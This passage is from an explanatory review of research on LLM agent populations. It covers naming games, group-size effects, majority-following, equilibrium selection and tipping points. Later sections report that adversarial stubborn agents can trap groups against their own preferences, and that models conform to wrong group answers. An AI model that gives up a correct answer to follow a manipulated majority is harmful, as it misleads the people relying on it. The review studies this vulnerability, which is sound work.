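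At first, the agreement seemed to come from shared habits alone. Six models met the test for a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept the full record for five of them, and in those five, each of the first 20 encounters was a match on the first name in the list. Random choices would match one time in ten.

However, all agents had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program recorded the first name whenever it couldn't read an answer. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models now needed 75 to 129 encounters, but they settled on the same name as before. They therefore preferred the name itself, and the common order had helped them act on that preference immediately. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Ashery and colleagues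 had shuffled the list from the start, so this flaw does not affect their results.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, but their answers did not predict their behaviour. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training-data objection.

Small changes to the prompt can determine whether agents form a convention. The Phi-3 model formed one in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description. The small version of Llama 3.1 never formed one with the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. A model's success or failure under one prompt is therefore poor evidence of whether it will reach agreement under another, although Ashery and colleagues did find biased consensus with two alternative prompts.

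In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) kept the original rules of the minimal naming game and used a language model only for the hearer's response. In groups of 150 agents, the program showed the hearer its own word list and a proposed word, and asked for a yes or no. If the hearer said yes, both agents kept only that word. If it said no, the hearer added the word to its list. Because the program deletes the other words after a yes, the objection that agreement is built into the code applies more strongly here than to the experiment by Ashery and colleagues.

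Phi-3, one of the three models De Nobili and colleagues tested, did not reach consensus at the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers least random, although their abstract states that all three models always did. After 175,000 encounters, its agents still had more than 30 words each on average. Phi-3 had answered yes to only about three quarters of the words that were already on its list. The wording of the question may be the cause. The model was asked "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. It could reasonably answer no because the word was already there, but the program treated that answer as a failure to recognise the word. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could shift these rates, but they did not test alternatives.

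Other follow-ups change the structure of the population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) varies the number of agents, again without mentioning the population in the prompt. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on fixed networks, after checking that they have no strong initial preference for a symbol. Neither Bin Tareaf nor De Nobili and colleagues tested a frontier model, and the only reasoning model Bin Tareaf tested was small. That model was also the only one that didn't take longer to agree when the lists were shuffled, although the name it settled on changed from A to E.

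## What changes as the number of agents grows?

The naming-game experiments described so far used groups of at most 200 agents. Two studies published in August 2026 tested larger groups, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, larger populations were more predictable, and 1,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o settled on the same word every time. In the other, groups above a certain size could no longer reach agreement, and the limit for reliable agreement with GPT-4o was about 80 agents.

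### A population in a lookup table

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured a model's response to every memory an agent could have and simulated whole populations from the results. (Three of the four researchers had run the original experiment with the letters Q and M.)

With two words to choose from, there are 1,365 such memories, of which 1,024 are full and 341 are shorter ones from the start of the game. A language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text. For each memory, the researchers took the scores of the two permitted words and converted them into probabilities with a softmax. A simulated agent then only has to look up its current memory in the table and draw a word with the listed probability.

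Such a simulation can be very large because no language model runs during it. Quadir says in a press release from City St George's, University of London, that the simulations range from two agents to a million. Using the table instead of running the models seems sound, since simulations based on it closely matched groups in which the models generated every answer.

The rules and payoffs were the same as in the experiment with Q and M. The agents were copies of GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with only one model in each population. They chose between words with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", instead of letters. The eleven pairs of words came from a data set for measuring bias in language models.

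### Amplified, induced and reversed bias

Flint and colleagues compared the word each model chose first, when its memory was empty, with the word that populations of 24 agents settled on. Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways.

Interaction between agents could amplify, create or reverse a preference. Llama and GPT-4o agents both initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than those first choices would suggest. Single agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African". Agents of both models initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but their populations more often settled on "gay".

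The direction and strength of the effect depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency between "her" and "his", yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his". For each word pair, Llama populations almost always chose the same word, while GPT-4o populations of this size showed only mild effects.

In the minimal naming game, agents with a fixed bias can produce amplification but not the other two effects. Language-model agents differ because their bias changes with the contents of their memory, as Llama 3.1's did with Q and M.

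"Neutral" here means that an agent's first choice is within one percentage point of an even split. A large enough group could amplify even that small a preference, but if 100 agents each chose a word with a probability of 51 per cent, a majority would choose it only about 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4o populations of that size settled on "African" in 98.1 per cent of runs, so most of the effect must have come from choices agents made after they began to interact.

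### Why larger populations are more predictable

For every model and every pair of words, one word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word, became more likely to win as the population grew. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African", based on 100,000 runs that reached agreement. The last column is not from the study. For comparison, it gives the chance that a majority of the group picks a word if each agent independently picks it 60 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly.

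| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Majority vote at 60% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 65% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

This is only an analogy, because the 60 per cent was chosen to fit and real agents influence one another. But it shows how a moderate lean in each agent can make the group's outcome nearly certain. Among three agents, chance matters a great deal because one unusual choice can change the majority. Among 1,000, unusual choices in opposite directions nearly cancel out, and the shared lean decides the outcome.

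Above some threshold, every population that reached agreement settled on the strong word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". The majority vote suggests why the threshold varies so widely. With a lean of 51 per cent, a vote needs 10,000 voters to be as decisive as a vote among 100 with a lean of 60 per cent, because the effect of chance shrinks only with the square root of the group's size.

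Small groups also reach agreement differently from large ones. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the group may agree within a few population rounds, so the first choices matter most. In a larger population, an early lead is rarely big enough to decide the outcome. Agents spend longer with mixed memories, and the outcome depends on the choices they make in that state.

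This is probably why Llama's preference for "straight" changed to "gay" only in populations of six or more, since smaller groups could agree before the later tendency had much effect. A tester who tried only groups of two to five agents would have missed the reversal.

Larger populations take only a little longer to reach agreement. The most common time to agreement, measured in population rounds, grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds about as many rounds as going from 100 to 1,000.

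### The mean-field limit

In a very large population, random fluctuations vanish and averages are enough to describe what happens. This is the mean-field limit. The replicator dynamics are one description of this kind, in which the averages are the shares of agents using each strategy. Flint and colleagues instead track the share of agents holding each memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, it changes at the rate

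dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term is negative because an agent with memory k normally replaces that memory at its next encounter. The double sum counts the agents that acquire memory k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. The lookup table supplies these probabilities because they depend only on how likely each agent is to say each word.

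At a fixed point, as many agents acquire each memory as lose it, so

x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j) for every memory k.

Consensus on either word is such a point, because every agent's memory then contains that word ten times, five as its own choice and five as its partner's, and the next encounter adds nothing new.

Whether consensus lasts depends on what happens after a rare deviation. Suppose everyone says A and one agent says B. Two agents now remember that B, and each makes five more choices before forgetting it. If those ten choices produce fewer than one new B on average, the deviation dies out and the consensus is stable. If they produce more, B spreads. (The exact calculation also has to include agents that remember several Bs, and uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix to find whether small deviations shrink or grow.)

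For most models and word pairs, either the strong consensus was stable and the weak one unstable, or both were stable. When both are stable, large populations still always end at the same one because they all start with every memory empty. Random fluctuations have little effect in a large population, so it moves to the consensus whose basin of attraction contains that starting state. Chance can carry a small population from the same start into the other basin.

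Some populations did not reach consensus. With "less" and "more", both consensus states were unstable for Llama, so large populations remained mixed. With "old" and "young", one consensus state was unstable and the other was on the border of stability, and large Llama populations often failed to agree. With "husband" and "wife", a few small QwQ-32B populations failed to agree because the weak consensus was on the border of stability, but large populations reliably reached the strong consensus.

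In the Llama cases, the agents' choice probabilities led them away from consensus, even though their incentives favoured it. Consensus on either word is a strict Nash equilibrium and earns every agent 100 points per encounter, while an evenly mixed population averages 25.

The growth in predictability also appeared with other memory lengths and sampling temperatures, with equal rewards and penalties, and when agents gave short reasons for their choices. But all the populations consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other.

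### When each agent sees the whole group

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied agents that see much more and remember nothing. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent starts with one of two opinions, split evenly across the group. At every step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, but not its own, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents earn no points, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree.

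The opinions were the letters k and z, and the program randomly swapped these labels between steps to remove any preference for one of them. This worked for the letters but not for "yes" and "no", because the models preferred "yes" too strongly.

The state of the group is a single number,

m = (number with the first opinion − number with the second) / N,

where N is the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion roughly followed the formula

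P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it always joins the larger side.

Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent joins the majority 69 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, it joins the majority only 55 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. On average, m changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m, which is close to (β − 1)m when m is small. An early lead therefore grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

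Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others. The equation is also another form of the softmax rule. Suppose an agent received a payoff of 1 for matching a random member of the group and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff of the first opinion would then be m higher than that of the second, and a softmax learner with temperature T would follow the formula above with β = 1/(2T). So the agents behave as if they were seeking payoffs in a coordination game, with some noise, although they receive none. When β is below 1, the equivalent learner explores so much that no convention can last.

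De Marzo told the journalist Esra Öz that every model tested followed the same law (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). But in the 2025 preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula and partly went against small majorities, and two of five alternative prompts produced a very different curve for Llama 3 70B.

### How large a group can agree completely?

A majority force above 1 is enough to create a lasting majority, but not to make everyone agree. Near full agreement, an agent still chooses the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. For the group to become unanimous without a rare stroke of luck, this number has to be about one or less, which gives the threshold

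β ≈ (ln N)/2.

De Marzo and colleagues reach the same result by asking when the normal fluctuations around the average are large enough to touch full agreement.

With a majority force of 2, a group of any size settles with about 98 per cent of its agents on one side. A group of 50, where the threshold is 1.96, has one dissenter on average and is unanimous about a third of the time. A group of 1,000, where the threshold is 3.45, has about 21 dissenters, and the chance that it is unanimous at a given moment is less than one in a hundred million. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows with the logarithm of the group's size, and below it, exponentially with size.

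In experiments with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, within an average of ten choices per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached it, and Llama 3 70B came close but did not reach it in time. Another experiment started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree into its two camps, repeating this until the groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

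In this set-up, the threshold rises slowly as the number of agents N grows, while for most models the majority force falls. The critical group size is the N at which the two are equal.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not reached |

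It is less clear why the majority force falls. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether longer lists make the majority harder to identify by asking the models for the most common letter in sequences of up to 501 letters. With splits between 40 and 60 per cent, most models answered correctly about 70 to 95 per cent of the time, and longer sequences made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as several stronger models, although it hardly followed majorities.

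The researchers conclude that the decline comes from the social nature of the prompt. The control shows that the models can find a majority when asked, but its sequences contained only letters, while the experimental prompt put a random name beside every opinion and never asked for the majority. Some of the decline could still come from the length and clutter of the list.

The critical sizes are also only estimates, based on where two curves cross. Because of the cost, the preprint reports only one full run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents. Critical size rose steeply with models' scores on standard benchmarks, but this trend is based on only a handful of models. De Marzo and colleagues compare the results with Dunbar's number, an estimate of roughly 150 to 250 for the number of relationships a person can maintain. Öz points out that people coordinate through relationships, language and shared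 goals, whereas these agents only saw lists of choices.

### Why the results differ

In the naming game, each agent sees only its last five encounters, whether the population is ten or a million. It therefore responds to a given memory the same way at any population size, and adding agents only reduces the effect of chance. In the opinion experiment, adding agents also changes how each one behaves, because everyone's prompt gets longer and the models respond by following the majority less closely.

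Memory probably helps too. An agent whose last five encounters all involved the same word has a strong reason to repeat it, and once a population agrees, every agent's memory looks like this. An agent without memory must choose again at every step based on the list it is shown. The naming-game prompt also offers points for a match. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that De Marzo expects adding rewards would make agreement easier.

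Flint and colleagues also mainly study which word a population agrees on, while De Marzo and colleagues study whether a population agrees at all. The opinion experiment by De Marzo and colleagues removes the preferences between options that decide the winner in the naming game. Chance can therefore lead a small naming-game population to agree on the weak word, whereas in the opinion experiment it can help a small group reach consensus by winning over the last few dissenters. Both effects fade as the group grows.

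Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of agreement. A naming-game population has converged once 98 per cent of recent encounters are matches, which requires about 99 per cent of choices to be the same. By that standard, a constant majority force of about 2.3 would be enough at any group size. A group of 1,000 with a majority force of 3 would have two or three dissenters on average, so it would pass the naming-game test but fall short of the threshold for unanimity. The definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because the majority force of some models dropped below 1 as groups grew, at which point there is no lasting majority by either standard.

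Since the studies differ in so many ways at once, it is hard to know how much each difference matters. One way to find out would be to give agents without memory a random sample of, say, 20 opinions from groups of different sizes. If the majority force then stayed constant, the growing list would be the likely cause of its decline. (In other settings, size changes the incentives as well, as it does when more firms compete in a market.)

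### What does testing one agent reveal?

An ordinary bias test gives the model no history, so in the naming game it would miss induced bias and give the wrong answer for reversed bias. It works best for very small groups, where first choices matter most.

But the simulations of a million agents used only measurements of single agents. A tester can therefore learn a great deal from one agent at a time, provided the tests cover everything the agent could see in use and the tester knows which agents will interact with each other. For agents that hold long conversations, no list of prompts could be complete, so running a population is the only practical option.

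A formula can sometimes replace the list. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same opinion experiment, but kept the models' preferences instead of removing them. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political or social, with some harmless ones such as pizza and pasta. A second number, h, now measures the preference for the first opinion:

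P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time, so a tester would reasonably conclude that it favours that opinion. But if everyone else holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 4 per cent of the time. A group that starts with everyone holding the second opinion therefore settles with about 94 per cent of its members holding it, despite their preference for the first. Random choices could eventually move a small group out of this state, but a large group would take far longer because many more agents would have to deviate at about the same time.

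Such a trap exists only if β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, with h between plus and minus

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met this condition for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then started groups of 50 with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

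The paper calls these states misaligned only in the sense that the group contradicts its members' own preference, and a preference for pizza has little to do with human values. Flint and colleagues state that the bias they study is internal to the task. The experimenters also gave the trapped groups a large majority at the start. In the example that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues describe in most detail, groups that started from an even split moved towards the opinion the model favoured, as a test of one agent would suggest.

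Failure is clearer when a question has a correct answer. Dolan describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models judged simple images, for example by picking the line that matched another in length. The models were always right when they answered alone, but started giving wrong answers when the prompt reported that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than when it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots".

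Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game study, told Quadir that testing a single group size is not enough. In populations like those in the naming game, once the result matches the mean-field prediction, adding more agents of the same kind should not change it. That may not hold for agents that read the whole group's opinions, since a group of 50 might agree easily and a group of 500 might not.

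### Older models

Both studies appeared in August 2026 but used much older models. The opinion experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest models in the naming game are from around the beginning of 2025. The general argument that chance matters less in larger populations does not depend on the model, but the thresholds and the winning words do.

The link between capability and critical size is not fully consistent. GPT-4o was released after the version of GPT-4 Turbo in the same study, yet its critical size was less than a tenth as large. If the link holds for current models, they may be able to agree in groups far larger than 1,000, and the limit may no longer matter in practice.

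De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues included some newer models and again found that more capable ones tend to follow the majority more closely. This would make agreement easier but could also make groups more likely to get trapped. However, they switched off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum in models that offered it. An agent that reasons at length might notice that the others' choices carry no information and ignore them, which would lower the majority force. It might also decide that joining the majority is sensible and do so more consistently, which would raise it.

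## Why does one equilibrium win over another, and what can overturn it?

When a game has several equilibria, the starting mix of strategies largely determines which one a population reaches first. If enough agents make mistakes or explore at once, the population can later cross into another equilibrium's basin of attraction. A deliberate push can have the same effect. Over a long period, which equilibrium wins depends on how hard each one is to leave, and the hardest to leave may not be the one with the highest payoff.

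### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if no player gets less in it than in the other equilibria and at least one player gets more. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the stag equilibrium is payoff dominant.

Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium and call the equilibrium with the larger product risk dominant. Here that is hare, with a product of 9 against 1 for stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is always the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action.

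Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players of the stag hunt would choose stag, but Harsanyi later withdrew that conclusion and favoured risk dominance. Researchers who study populations avoid this dispute by examining which equilibrium simple agents will end up in if they sometimes make mistakes.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose each agent chooses the best reply to the previous round's mix of actions, but occasionally takes the other action by mistake. If ten agents all hunt stag, three mistakes in one round are enough to make everyone switch to hare, because the share hunting stag falls to 70 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. If all ten hunt hare, it takes eight mistakes in one round to make them switch to stag. In a large population, just over 25 per cent of agents must make a mistake in the same round to cause the switch to hare, and just over 75 per cent to cause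 the switch to stag.

The table shows how long each switch takes on average if agents make mistakes independently.

| Agents | Error rate | Rounds before leaving all-stag | Rounds before leaving all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 87 | 620 million |
| 10 | 1% | 8,800 | 230 trillion |
| 100 | 5% | 370 billion | about 3 × 10⁷⁶ |

Rare mistakes therefore favour the worse outcome. In the long run, ten agents with a 5 per cent error rate spend about one round in seven million at the stag equilibrium. A lower error rate lengthens the population's stay at both equilibria, but it lengthens the stay at hare far more. As the error rate approaches zero, the share of time spent at hare approaches 100 per cent. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if a population keeps spending a substantial share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero.

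*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and a paper by Peyton Young in the same issue of *Econometrica* helped establish this approach. Kandori, Mailath and Rob find that far fewer equilibria survive in the long run when errors can occur in every period. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the link between stochastic stability and risk dominance in games like this one holds for a fairly wide range of behavioural rules.

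The calculation above assumes that agents are equally error-prone at both equilibria, and its result can change when they are not. Suppose ten agents err 10 per cent of the time at the hare equilibrium but only 0.1 per cent of the time at the stag equilibrium. They then leave the hare equilibrium after about 2.7 million rounds and the stag equilibrium after about 8.4 million, so they spend roughly three quarters of their time hunting stag.

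Imitation can also change the result. If agents copy whichever action earned more on average in the last round, two hare hunters who switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet will earn 4 each, and the others may follow them. The stag equilibrium can then be the stochastically stable one. But *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* shows that, in a model of this kind, a large enough population plays the risk-dominant action nearly all the time at any fixed error rate, however low. A large population always contains some mistaken stag hunters, and most of them meet hare hunters and get nothing, so a lucky meeting between two of them barely raises their average.

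### How long is the long run?

A hundred agents that start at the stag equilibrium would need hundreds of billions of rounds to leave it, so in practice they stay there. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) acknowledges a common criticism of the theory, that when errors are rare enough, the time to escape the "wrong" equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents.

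They show that the wait can be short if errors are a little more common. Their agents use the softmax rule, under which a mistake is more likely when it loses less payoff, so a few mistakes can set off the same shift to hare as among the exploring Q-learners. Above a critical level of noise, the expected wait has an upper limit that does not depend on population size. If agents err at least 12 per cent of the time when everyone else conforms, the noise is always high enough, however small the risk-dominant equilibrium's advantage.

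For this stag hunt, the critical error rate is only about 2.7 per cent, which corresponds to the temperature of 0.28 at which the stag resting point disappeared for Q-learners. A large population that starts with an error rate of 5 per cent goes from all-stag to 95 per cent hare after about seven choices per agent. The hundred agents in the table also erred 5 per cent of the time, but their error rate stayed constant as the payoff lost by a mistake fell. To predict how long an equilibrium will last, we therefore need to know both how often agents make mistakes and how that frequency changes once others start to deviate.

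### Critical mass

Agents can also depart from an equilibrium on purpose. Committed agents make the same choice in every round, whatever happens. The critical mass is the smallest share of them that can move the whole population to that choice. In the stag hunt, committed hare hunters can overturn the stag equilibrium when they make up just over 25 per cent of the population, if the other agents see the whole population and choose the best reply.

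In the naming game, every name pays the same once everyone uses it, so agents of this kind would switch only if more than half the population were committed to a new name. Agents with a limited view switch sooner. Suppose each one uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If c is the committed share and x is the share of all choices that use the new name, the population can settle only where

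x = c + (1 − c)f(x),

where f(x) is the probability that at least three of five random partners used the new name. When c is below about 16.5 per cent, this equation has a solution in which most agents keep the old name. Above that, the only solution is x = 1. A small committed group succeeds because some agents meet several of its members in a row, switch, and then influence others. If agents follow the majority of their last 11 partners instead, such streaks are less likely and the critical mass rises to about 24 per cent.

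*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent for tipping thresholds in theoretical models, and cites an experiment with human groups by Centola and colleagues (2018) that supported a threshold of 25 per cent. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. These estimates are harder to interpret because researchers can't easily tell who was committed or what else was changing. Laboratory thresholds may be more predictable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

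### From one agent in 48 to two thirds of the population

Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass in their language-model populations, using the letters Q and M. In each population, every agent started out using the same letter, with a memory full of successful matches on it. The researchers then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. For most models, they recorded the smallest committed group that could overturn the convention within 30 population rounds.

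For Llama 3, a committed group of 2 per cent, or one agent out of 48, was enough to overturn the weak convention, Q. For Llama 2, overturning the strong convention took 67 per cent, or 16 agents out of 24. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. When the committed group was too small to overturn a convention, the population settled into a mixture of the two letters.

The payoffs cannot explain a threshold of 67 per cent. If 60 per cent of agents are committed to Q and the rest use M, an agent earns an average of 40 points per encounter by choosing Q and 10 by choosing M. An agent seeking the higher payoff would already have switched to Q. The remaining Llama 2 agents must have kept using M because of how the model responds to its memory.

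Ashery and colleagues attribute the range of thresholds to the size and depth of each convention's basin of attraction. The strong convention's basin is larger, so more population states lead to it, and deeper, so the population is harder to dislodge. Depth depends on what agents do after a disturbance. Near the strong convention, their memories soon make them unlikely to try the other letter. Near the weak convention, they keep trying the other letter, and each attempt adds it to a partner's memory. This resembles the stag hunt with unequal error rates, where agents stay longest at the equilibrium they rarely leave by mistake.

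The contrast between models is more reliable than the exact percentages. The percentages are coarse because one agent makes up about 4 per cent of a population of 24, and a small group that failed within the 30-round limit might have succeeded later. Llama 3 agents also remembered only three encounters, while the others remembered five.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems by extending their mean-field equation to include a committed share p. They tested four small or medium-sized open-weight models on eight words for emotions, measuring the critical mass in both directions for each of the 28 pairs. The critical mass still varied widely. In a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could move the population from one word to another, but the reverse took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the figures were closer, at 21 and 29 per cent.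 In one case, a word gave way to another spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could produce a stable consensus in the opposite direction. The critical mass varied with population size at first but then settled at a constant value, so these differences are not an accident of small populations.

Their calculations also show that committed agents both push a population across the boundary between basins and move the boundary itself, because everyone else now meets them regularly and remembers their choices. As the committed share grows, the current convention's basin shrinks and the rival's expands. Some pairs of words need a much larger committed share than others to tip the population.

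A convention that resists one rival may give way to another. Flint and colleagues found that moving a population through an intermediate word sometimes required fewer committed agents at each stage than a direct switch, or made an otherwise impossible switch possible. But the two stages together required fewer agents than the direct switch in less than 10 per cent of the routes with one intermediate word. The calculation removes the old word from the options after each stage, so some of these routes might fail in a population where agents could still use it.

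### Pushing a group against its own preference

De Marzo and colleagues also studied tipping points in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, which reports the version of the opinion experiment that kept the models' preferences. Most groups had 50 agents, all running the same model.

The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Gemma 3, four Qwen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. The hundred pairs of opinions included "mandatory voting" and "voluntary voting", "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic", and "cats" and "dogs". The models saw only the labels, without arguments or context.

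The paper's main example is Gemma 3 27B choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided settled on self-identification. When 70 per cent of agents started with biological classification, some runs ended with each opinion. When 90 per cent did, almost all runs ended with biological classification, because the majority force outweighed the agents' preference. Llama 3.1 8B groups moved towards self-identification from every starting mix, and Gemma groups likewise always moved towards "renewable energy" when the alternative was "fossil fuels".

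De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the effect outlasts the pressure by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removing them. In the Gemma example, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 others to "biological sex classification", and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. With energy sources, the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents were gone, even when there had been 225 of them.

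The formula for the majority force explains the difference. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, and let s be 1 if they support the first opinion and −1 if they support the second. The ordinary agents' average opinion m then settles where

m = tanh[β(M + h)], with M = (m + zs)/(1 + z).

M is the average opinion of the whole group, including the stubborn agents. The group tips when z becomes so large that the solution on its original side disappears. The table shows the share of the whole group that must be stubborn to tip it when h, the strength of the preference, is 0.2 or zero.

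| | Majority force β = 2 | Majority force β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Push against the agents' preference | 28% | 36% |
| Agents have no preference | 16% | 24% |
| Push towards the agents' preference | 4% | 13% |

The favoured opinion behaves like a strong convention and the other like a weak one. When β is 2, removing the stubborn agents does not bring a tipped group back, but a much smaller push in the other direction does. A stronger majority force makes a group harder to tip and to bring back. More capable models could therefore get trapped on more questions, but an attacker would also need more stubborn agents to trap them.

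The paper's abstract says that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can cause such shifts. That is true for some pairs of opinions, where fewer than 10 per cent were enough, but the 35 adversarial agents in the main example made up 41 per cent of the whole group. A smaller minority could have the same effect by posting more often, since agents respond to the opinions they see.

The researchers also increased and then decreased the number of stubborn agents in steps, and the group switched sides at a different number on the way up than on the way down. The gap between the two numbers may be somewhat exaggerated, because groups close to a tipping point change slowly and may not have settled before they were measured. The researchers allowed 50 updates after each change, which is an average of one choice per ordinary agent if an update means the same as elsewhere in the paper. The test in which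 the stubborn agents left is better evidence that the shift can last.

All five versions of the prompt produced the S-shaped response to majorities, but some pairs of opinions trapped a group under one prompt and not another. In groups of 20 to 500 agents with three of the models, the majority force stayed about the same or rose as groups grew, while preferences weakened. In the earlier opinion experiment, the majority force fell with group size for most models, so the effect of size seems to depend on the model or the question.

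### Does it matter whether there is a right answer?

In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is worse because everyone gets 3 instead of 4. In the naming game, agents earn 100 points per encounter whichever letter they all use, so in a successful takeover they lose points only from the matches they miss during the change. This may partly explain the low thresholds, since the payoffs give agents no reason to defend one letter over another. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs in future work. Until someone does, it is unclear whether one agent in 48 could overturn a convention that was better than the alternative.

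Most of the opinion pairs have no agreed answer either, so a group that contradicts its members' preference may not have chosen anything harmful or false. When a question has a right answer, a group should be less likely to get it wrong if the model strongly prefers that answer. The more strongly the agents conform, the stronger that preference must be. According to the formula, a group with a majority force of 2 cannot stay trapped if its agents choose the favoured answer more than about 74 per cent of the time when the others are evenly divided. This threshold rises to 93 per cent with a majority force of 3 and about 99 per cent with a force of 4.

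*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) reports visual tests in which models that were always right alone sometimes followed a wrong group. This suggests that even certainty may not be enough to keep a model from conforming. But the experimenters made up the group's answers. If the same models had started with their own judgments, all of them would have been right, and there would have been no wrong majority to follow. A stronger test would let a population answer such a question independently, add a minority that always gives the same wrong answer, and measure how large the minority must be for the error to spread and whether the error persists after the minority leaves.

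## How do network structure and memory change the outcome?

In most of the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Agents in real systems often deal with only a few partners, so each neighbourhood can settle on its own convention. Whether these conventions later merge depends on the links between neighbourhoods, how much agents remember, and how they respond to conflicting evidence.

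### Two neighbourhoods, two names

In a simple example, eight agents form two clusters of four. Each agent is linked to three others and meets only those three. Ten of the twelve links are within the clusters and two run between them, so four agents have one partner in the other cluster. One cluster uses name A and the other uses name B. As in the experiment with Q and M, agents gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch.

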